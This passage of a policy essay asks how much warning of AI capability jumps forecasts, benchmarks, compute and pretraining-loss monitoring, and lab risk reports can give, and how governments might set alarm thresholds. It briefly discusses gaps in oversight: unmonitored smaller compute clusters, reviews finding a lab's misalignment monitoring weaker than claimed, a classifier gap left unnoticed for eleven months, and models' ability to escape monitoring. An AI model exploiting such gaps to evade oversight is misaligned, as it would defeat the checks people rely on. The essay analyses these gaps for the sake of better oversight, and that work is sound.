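Events in 2026 support part of each argument. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes an open letter that more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed at the end of July. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace AI development. These employees work close to the best information, and they stated their concern publicly before anyone had built an undisputed general AI, as we would expect if Grace's argument is right.

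People still disagree about how close general AI is. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord mentions a February article in *Nature* arguing that current AI already counts as general AI. Many people who expect slower progress put human-level AI 10 or 20 years away. Yudkowsky had thought the signs might one day become so blatant that people would openly say general AI was ten years away, while others still denied it.

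He seems to have been right about the disagreement but too pessimistic about how much it would silence people. It is too early to say whether the people who spoke up will get a response in time.

### Public forecasts

Public forecasts gave almost no warning of the Riemann proof, but they have shown that the general risk of a jump is rising. In a graph Ord reproduces, the average forecast wait for general AI on Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 within five years. If we treat those figures as medians and assume a constant hazard rate, the chance of general AI arriving in the next year rose from about 1.4% to 13%. Anyone following the site had years to notice this rise but could not tell from it which year to prepare for.

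The lead time would be longer if forecasters regularly answered questions with short deadlines, such as whether a jump will happen in the next three months. They would have to give a new answer each time, whereas they can leave a forecast of 2035 unrevised. Having something at stake also helps, as in Litt's bet. Secrecy shortens the lead time, because forecasters mostly respond to what laboratories publish. A forecaster could treat a laboratory's silence as evidence, as Flyorov did in 1942, but companies have many reasons to be silent.

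### Test scores

A change in the pace of AI progress shows up in test scores only after a delay. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight types of curve to four measures of ability, then checked how well each curve predicted later scores, mainly up to six months ahead. Progress had sped up on three of the measures. The best fit used one trend for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, and another for earlier models. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models had. Several other accelerating curves predicted well, so the researchers could not determine the growth rate.

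Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the break in its index of overall ability to April 2024, after which the best score grew almost twice as fast. Such a break takes time to spot. If an index has been rising by 8 points a year and speeds up to 16, after five months it is only about 3 points above the old trend. That is about the margin of error on one model's score. For example, Epoch AI gave Gemini 3 Pro 154 points, with a range from 151.5 to 158.4. A forecaster might need a year of scores to be sure the trend had changed.

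Even a clear rise can be hard to interpret, because no scale of AI ability has units of equal size, as the Celsius scale does for temperature (Lewis 2026, *General capability*). Whether a new model is a big leap or a small step therefore depends partly on the test.

Forecasts based on the same jump can also differ enormously. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Claude Mythos Preview, considers what would happen if the length of task that AI can complete doubled every month after the model's announcement in April 2026. Starting from 87 hours, seven doublings by the end of the year would give 11,136 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The older rate of one doubling every seven months would give 174 hours, or about a month of work. The author thinks the faster case is unlikely but worth examining.

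METR (2026) tested the next model, Mythos 5, on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks before the model's release in June. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved before. The results were consistent with a roughly on-trend advance, but METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities without more hard tasks. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure.

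A test can give no warning of a capability jump above its ceiling. Evaluators could lengthen the lead time by writing harder tasks before models master the existing ones, but longer tasks are more expensive to write, and faster progress means models master them sooner.

### Computing power and training loss

Governments could also watch how much computing power, or compute, companies use to train their models. Large training runs need large data centres, which are hard to hide. If a model's abilities depended only on compute, nobody could make a big jump without first buying the chips, so outsiders would have months of notice.

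*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives reasons to doubt this. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the recent growth in abilities has come from algorithmic progress, meaning methods that get more out of the same compute. Anthropic used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that were the best available at the time. Public estimates of their training compute have typically been too high.

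Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. An ability that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A regulator who watches only for training runs above 10²⁶ operations would not notice when a laboratory reached that ability with the smaller run. A laboratory that never increased the size of its runs would gain as much in those two years as if it had used nine times the compute with today's methods.

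backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, calls this bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computer clusters, since smaller, unmonitored ones may soon be enough to train dangerous models. Vladimir Nesov replies that Kaplan's statement covers only most of the models. Anthropic's largest ones may have used more, so a compute threshold might still have caught them.

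Total spending on research compute may be a better sign of coming progress than the size of any one training run, because laboratories use compute to test new methods. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models the speed of progress as proportional to L^0.55 × C^0.45, where L is research labour, human or AI, and C is research compute. In this model, doubling the speed of progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour if compute stays the same, but only twice as much of each if both grow together. An outsider who can see a company's research compute growing quickly therefore has some warning of faster progress, even if its training runs stay the same size.

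In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed watching pretraining loss instead. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and the loss falls as its predictions improve. Kaplan agrees that loss can help forecast a model's strength after pretraining. But it doesn't measure gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

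Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 had nearly the same loss as GPT-4 almost three years earlier, although it was far more capable. The loss then fell a long way between GPT-5.2 and GPT-6.2. Similarly, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of abilities. Someone who watched only the loss would have missed the gains of 2023 to 2025.

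The recent fall in OpenAI's loss could still be an early warning. Radar Digital reports METR's estimate that the loss has fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025, while measures of ability have not sped up to match. Abilities may improve later, once reinforcement learning has built on the gains. Or the fall may be partly an artefact of measurement, which Ord suspects and OpenAI cannot exclude, since it tested the loss on a small sample. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss. Like Häggström's driver in the fog, forecasters can now measure the speed of progress better but still can't see how close a jump is.

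### AI's share of AI research

If AI does more of the work of improving AI, progress may speed up, so it makes sense to watch AI's share of that work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025, but code is a loose measure of progress. According to Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), METR estimates that Anthropic's test scores improved as much in the last year as they previously would have in two, and that AI's help caused about 80% of the acceleration. METR attaches "substantial uncertainty" to that share, and Tadepalli puts the share below half, because the company probably also gave its faster researchers more compute.

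Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for this danger. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with the company that Anthropic's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, the warning should have come in July, but the public learned of the possibility when METR published its review, 113 days after the date the assessment covers.

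Outsiders could not check the judgement either. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it.

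Regularly publishing measurements of AI development inside labs would give more warning of a jump. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic also plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access comparable to that of its own risk staff.

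The speed-up itself shortens the warning that every other sign gives. Suppose a sign usually appears one year of ordinary progress before a jump. If the pace of progress doubles, the same sign gives only six months' notice, while governments still take just as long to pass a law.

### What a laboratory knows before it publishes

A laboratory can know about a jump before anyone else, as General Groves did in 1944. Alpöge had the Riemann proof for only a few days before the public heard of it, but a company may keep a new model private for much longer. In mid-July 2026, Anthropic's most capable model was unreleased, and Mowshowitz reports that OpenAI's next internal model is again well ahead of GPT-6.2 on loss.

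Some jumps may surprise the laboratory too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, describes methods whose benefit grows with the size of the training run. In his hypothetical example, a new method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient but a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. Researchers who tried it only at small scale would see little reason to expect a jump. Davidson thinks companies probably measure their algorithmic progress every few months, and asks them to publish the results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists as one of its limitations that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

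A laboratory also needs tests that would reveal a change. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined whether Anthropic's methods would do this for misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developers did not intend. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public report made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

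The review was relatively lightweight, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Still, a capability jump would remove their main reason for thinking the risk is low, and test results might not change much afterwards. The August report gives other grounds for caution. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's best task-based tests of automated research no longer distinguish one model from the next. Anthropic also disclosed that it had gone eleven months without noticing a gap in one of the classifiers it uses to filter dangerous requests.

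Laboratories can give everyone else more warning by releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, or by letting evaluators test it during training. Competition discourages both, because an unreleased model earns less and disclosing methods helps rivals.

### A worked example

An alarm's usefulness depends on how many jumps it catches. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 10% chance of a capability jump in any year, and a government raises an alarm when a calibrated forecast for the year reaches 40%. The government can then raise the alarm in at most a quarter of years, because more frequent alarms would imply jumps in more than 10% of years.

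If about ten jumps happen in 100 years and the forecast reaches 40% before half of them, five alarms are correct. Alarms at 40% are right 40% of the time if the forecast is calibrated, so there are 12.5 alarms in total, of which 7.5 are false. The other five jumps happen in the 87.5 years without an alarm, so each of those years still has a 5.7% risk of a jump.

| Share of jumps that follow an alarm | Alarms in 100 years | Correct | False | Jumps without warning | Chance of a jump in a quiet year |
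|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 25 | 10 | 15 | 0 | 0% |
| 80% | 20 | 8 | 12 | 2 | 2.5% |
| 50% | 12.5 | 5 | 7.5 | 5 | 5.7% |
| 20% | 5 | 2 | 3 | 8 | 8.4% |
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10% |

A warning system that catches fewer jumps also raises fewer false alarms. A government that has seen no false alarms might therefore think its system works well, when the system may never react.

Suppose a cheap precaution, such as keeping software patched and emergency plans up to date, costs the government 1 unit a year and prevents a loss of 25 if a jump comes. This is worthwhile at any yearly risk above 4%, so in the middle row the government should do it every year, whether or not there is an alarm. It should drop the precaution in years without an alarm only if more than two thirds of jumps follow an alarm. An expensive measure that costs 15 and prevents a loss of 50 is worthwhile only above 30%,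 so the government should use it only when there is an alarm. Over 100 years, responding to the 12.5 alarms costs 187.5 units and prevents losses of 250, even though most of the alarms are false.

Nobody knows which row of the table describes AI, and the answer depends on the observer. The proofs of 2026 belong near the bottom for people who relied on public forecasts, but much nearer the top for the people who produced them.

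### The case for useful warning, and against it

Most measures of AI ability have moved along fairly steady trends, which is the best reason to expect useful warning. Mythos Preview was only about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, and Mythos 5 then looked roughly on trend to METR. A government that had planned for models a year ahead of the trend would have been ready for both.

Laboratories can also test for specific dangers before they release a model. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes safety frameworks in which developers name in advance the abilities that would pose intolerable risks without enough safeguards, such as helping people with basic technical training make biological weapons. Developers then use test results to guide decisions about development and release. Together with staged release, this can give outsiders weeks or months to prepare.

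However, a steady trend in scores does not guarantee steady effects. An AI that can do 95% of the work of a research project still needs people for the rest, while one that can do all of it may not, and the two might differ by only a few points on a test. The count of solved mathematics problems, for example, stayed near zero until May 2026. Trends are also most reliable for abilities that people already measure. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where computers can check the answers, so they may be a poor guide to other abilities.

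The institutions that would give the warning also have trouble assessing models. Tests become too easy to measure further gains, companies redact evidence, and METR needed months to judge whether one threshold had been crossed. These problems are likely to matter most during a rapid jump, when there is least time to solve them.

On balance, the evidence suggests there will be early warning that AI is advancing quickly and that large jumps are possible. There is much less reason to expect warning of a particular jump. Outsiders who do get such warning will probably have a few days to a few months.

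### Planning for a range of dates

In *Broad Timelines*, Ord advises planning for both early and late arrival of transformative AI rather than trying to choose between them. He loosely defines transformative AI as AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and would be powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned. His median date is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

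Even forecasters known for predicting early dates give wide ranges. Ord cites Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, whose most likely year for AI that matches top experts at almost all mental work is 2028. But Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance that it will arrive by then. His median is 2030, and his 80% range runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. His forecast implies a 28% chance of arrival during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next, 13% during the one after and 24% later. By this forecast, a government that planned only for the most likely term would have a 65% chance of planning for the wrong one.

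Ord warns against responding to this uncertainty by picking whichever credible date is most convenient. He compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. He also warns against waiting for the uncertainty to clear. He thinks it is very unlikely to clear until events are upon us, when only blunt, hurried responses will be left.

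Ord recommends giving early dates for transformative AI somewhat more weight than their probability alone would justify, because the world is least prepared for them. He also defends work that takes years to have an effect, such as founding a research field or training students. A book takes about five years to have an effect, and he sees a one-in-five chance of transformative AI before then, so the book keeps about 80% of its expected value. He accepts that work done now may be more valuable because few people are doing it, which favours quicker projects.

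Ord's argument depends partly on how wide the range is. Someone who is confident that AI will transform the world within three years should not start a five-year project, but Ord replies that too many well-informed people disagree for anyone to be that confident. The poor record of narrow forecasts in other fields supports him.

### What to prepare, and when to act

People who expect useful warning can put more effort into plans that start only when one comes. These plans need good tests, a named person who decides, and emergency powers already in law, because a government cannot write a statute in the few weeks it might have. This approach keeps spending low in quiet years, but it fails if a jump comes without warning.

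People who expect little warning should prefer measures that work whenever the jump comes. These include protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) from theft, fixing software flaws before AI finds them, and researching how to control AI systems. The extra tanks on the Golan Heights were a measure of this kind, since they helped even though the forecast was wrong. Such measures cost money every year, and some will prove unnecessary.

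The worked example suggests doing both, with the cheap measures running all the time and the expensive ones tied to an alarm threshold. Setting the threshold in advance also addresses part of Yudkowsky's worry. If a government has published which test result will trigger which action, officials do not have to decide under pressure whether acting will make them look foolish. Yudkowsky suggests that people who intend to work on AI safety later spend a couple of hours every six months writing down the best plan they can devise now, and that they publish it.

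A threshold helps only if it still applies when AI reaches it. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic, who objects that the company's revised safety policy dropped its commitment to slow or stop unilaterally if it could not show that the risk was acceptable. Amodei defends the change as necessary for flexibility. He has a point, since a rule written two years earlier may measure the wrong thing, and Anthropic also updated its threshold for automated AI research in 2026. But the rules are a weak commitment if the company can change them whenever it likes.

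Under Pachocki's proposal, companies would agree on limits for pretraining loss and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. This proposal has a related weakness. Kaplan warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which may bring other safety problems. According to Radar Digital, Anthropic would rather combine measures of a finished model's abilities, its ability to escape monitoring, and how much of the development work AI does.

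Whatever the measure, the rule has to cover unclear results, because evaluators' findings will probably tend to resemble METR's, that a threshold had plausibly been crossed. A company that acts only on proof of a crossing will tend to act late. If it must instead show that its model is still below the threshold, it will sometimes pause unnecessarily, and the harm from those pauses has to be weighed against the harm from missing a jump.
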